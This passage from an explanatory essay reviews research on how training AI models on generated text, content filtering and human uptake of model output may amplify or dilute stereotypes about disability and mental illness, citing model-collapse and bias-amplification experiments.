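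A preference for likely output can explain the results for both the photographs and the text. "Female" was already the majority label for the photographs, so choosing the likeliest label made it more common. Toxic sentences became rarer because they were a minority of the text. If 10 percent of the training sentences about mental illness mention violence, a model that favours likely sentences should mention it less than 10 percent of the time. A prompt that makes violence likely, such as a request for a crime story about a man with schizophrenia, would be an exception.

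The same preference can remove harmless rare material. Model collapse is the gradual loss of unlikely content, and eventually of quality, when models train on their own output. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, tested this with logical expressions because a program can check whether they are correct. The output stayed correct but became less varied, and fresh data slowed the loss of variety but didn't stop it.

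Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained a series of image generators, each on the output of the one before. With photographs of celebrities, a minority group eventually disappeared from the generated images. With pictures of digits, all the images came to resemble a "3". Training only on the previous model's output is a worst case, and the decline was slower in an experiment where half the training data was real.

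Text about disability could lose variety in the same way. Unusual accounts would be most at risk, and a corpus could lose them while also becoming less hostile.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested more directly whether bias in text compounds. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies, then on biographies it had generated, for five rounds. The model either completed the openings of real biographies or wrote whole ones after seeing three examples. Half the experiments continued training the same model, while the others started each round from an earlier copy, so that only the generated text carried over.

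The researchers measured how much the model's success at recognising someone's profession depended on gender. A higher score means a larger gap between men and women:

| Generated text | Model in each round | Before | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed openings | Same model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 |
| Whole biographies | Same model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 13.5 |
| Completed openings | Earlier copy | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
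| Whole biographies | Earlier copy | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.9 |

The gap widened after one round of training on generated text in every experiment, which is good evidence that such training can strengthen a bias. The evidence that the bias keeps growing is weaker, because scores rose and fell by several points from round to round. Only one score returned to its starting level, and this doesn't show that the bias faded, because by then the model did no better than guessing on a general knowledge test.

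Proskurina and colleagues describe the increase in bias as consistent, but their other measures are mixed. When the same model completed openings throughout, its preference for gender stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs ended at 55.6 percent, slightly below the 57.8 percent measured before it was trained on any generated text.

Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* reports a steadier rise, with GPT-2 becoming more right-leaning each time it was retrained on its own political news. Three attempted remedies failed to stop the change. The same family of models became more politically skewed in this experiment but no more toxic in another, so a result for one association is a poor basis for predicting others.

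### When filters remove first-hand accounts

Hutchinson and colleagues worried that moderation would remove what disabled people write about themselves and leave what others write about them. This would distort a corpus, but the distortion wouldn't necessarily reinforce itself. If a filter removes 10 percent of first-hand accounts every year and people keep writing as before, the loss stays at 10 percent. It grows only if people whose posts disappear stop writing, or if developers train the next filter on the text the last one left.

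There is some indirect evidence that filters remove disabled people's accounts. Toxicity models give higher toxicity scores to harmless sentences about mental illness, and C4's banned-word filter removed many pages in African American English. But these studies sorted text by wording, subject or dialect and did not record which writers were disabled, so they don't show how many disabled people's accounts a filter removes.

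The Jigsaw comments give a rough idea of how much deleting toxic comments could reduce the share about mental illness. If a website had deleted every comment labelled toxic, it would have lost 21 percent of comments about mental illness and 8 percent of all comments. The share about mental illness would then have fallen from 1.21 to 1.04 percent, a drop of about a seventh. Some of the deleted comments would have used mental illness as an insult, so the remaining ones might have portrayed it more fairly.

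Most of the evidence for an effect on later writing comes from theory and simulation. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that serves one group badly, so its members use the model less and supply less data for the next version. Wyllie and colleagues simulated a similar process by selecting real training examples in proportion to a classifier's own predictions, and whatever the classifier predicted too rarely became rarer in the data.

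They also found a partial remedy. In one experiment, they reversed the loss by giving each classifier training batches with a more even balance of groups. To do this for disability, a developer would have to know which texts disabled people had written, and many writers don't say whether they are disabled.

Chatbots could also reduce the number of first-hand accounts that people post online. According to *Disclosure is not destigmatization* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), some people find it easier to talk about distress with an AI system than with other people. Someone who confides in a chatbot instead of posting on a forum adds nothing to the public web. It is unclear how often this happens, and many people who confide in chatbots might never have posted anyway.

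### Readers who take on a model's bias

Even if developers kept all generated text out of their corpora, readers could still absorb a stereotype from model output and repeat it in their own writing. That would raise p₀, the stereotype's rate in human text.

People can learn a program's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had volunteers classify images for a made-up medical task, with advice from a system that made systematic errors. The volunteers made the same errors and kept making them after the advice stopped.

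In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether a bias can pass from people to a program and back. Their first volunteers had a slight tendency to judge groups of faces as sad rather than happy. A program trained on those judgments had a stronger tendency, and new volunteers who interacted with it also became more likely to see sadness. Few people have firm opinions about ambiguous faces like these, so opinions about schizophrenia may be harder to shift.

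*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments, which are closer to the decisions that affect people with a diagnosis. Participants who worked with a moderately biased model copied its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was severe. If people respond to disability bias in the same way, a model's polite doubt about whether an autistic candidate could cope might influence a manager more than an insult would.

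The paper concludes that biases "compound across generations" as biased decisions feed into the data for the next model. The hiring experiments don't establish this, because they tested only the model's effect on people. Even in a complete loop, bias can settle at a slightly higher level instead of continuing to grow, as the equation for training data shows.

Text generated by a language model can weaken a stereotype as well as spread it. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* (de Vries and Schaub, 2026) reviews experiments by Mittal and colleagues on attitudes to people with opioid addiction. Participants who read stigmatising AI-generated text became more punitive and less supportive of treatment, while those who read text that avoided stigma responded more compassionately.

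A model can also repeat users' own attitudes back to them. The same review describes a test in which models often used the labels "addict" and "alcoholic", particularly when the user had used them first. A parent who asks about "my addict son" is therefore more likely to see the word in the answer than one who asks about a son with an addiction.

Some chatbots are designed to reduce stigma, for instance by encouraging empathy or simulating contact with someone who has a mental illness. Chen and colleagues report that these chatbots have reduced blame, fear and the desire to keep a distance from people with mental illness. They found no comparable evidence for ordinary conversations with a chatbot. In those conversations, people may speak more freely but still expect an employer or a relative to judge them.

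### Which way the loops push now

Bender and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT, when models were more likely to produce openly hostile text. Generated text on the web is now mostly cheerful. Dolezal and colleagues scored websites for positive sentiment, and the average was 0.70 for AI-generated or AI-assisted sites and 0.34 for the rest.

For disability, this probably pushes later corpora towards the inspirational stereotype. In the study by Bombieri and colleagues, at most 47 percent of the Reddit posts by disabled people were positive, compared with nearly all the posts that chat models wrote. If 24 percent of such posts in a corpus were generated, about 60 percent of all the posts would be positive (0.76 × 47 + 0.24 × 100). If 60 percent were generated, about 79 percent would be positive. These figures are only illustrative, because the forums may be gloomier than disabled people's writing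 in general. Still, adding generated posts could change a corpus substantially even before any model learned from the mixture.

Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted websites were on average 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other websites were. A later model trained on many similar posts about overcoming a challenge would have fewer examples of pain, debt or an ordinary working day to learn from.

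It is less clear whether generated text would strengthen or weaken the association between mental illness and violence. In the story experiment that included Nick's application for a room, people wrote a larger gap between ill and healthy characters than any chat model did. This suggests that generated stories might dilute the prejudice in human ones. But the experiment compared the models with volunteers, not with the models' training text, and it covered all negative outcomes, not only violence.

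News reports may be an exception. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from American newspapers in summer 2025 that found AI use in about 9 percent, mostly at small local outlets. When a reporter has a model turn a police statement about an assault by someone with schizophrenia into a story, the model may choose gentler words. But the newspaper has still decided to report the assault, so the link between schizophrenia and violence would remain in the corpus.

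The harsher judgments found in vignette studies may reach later training text less directly, because a model's private advice to a landlord or employer seldom appears online. That advice could still affect what people write. Someone who lost a flat because of it might post about the experience, and the post would add to the association between mental illness and homelessness even though it accurately described discrimination.

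None of these studies followed an association with mental illness or disability through a complete loop. The experiments on repeated training tracked gender, politics, toxicity and the contents of images, and the work on opioid stigma measured readers' attitudes but not what they wrote afterwards.

Proskurina and colleagues' method would need only modest changes. Researchers could replace the biographies with stories about people with schizophrenia, diabetes or no illness, and make generated text about a quarter of each new corpus, to match its share of the web. They could then count the violent plots in each round. If a program did the counting, they would need to check its accuracy in every round, because later models might describe violence in words the program would not recognise.
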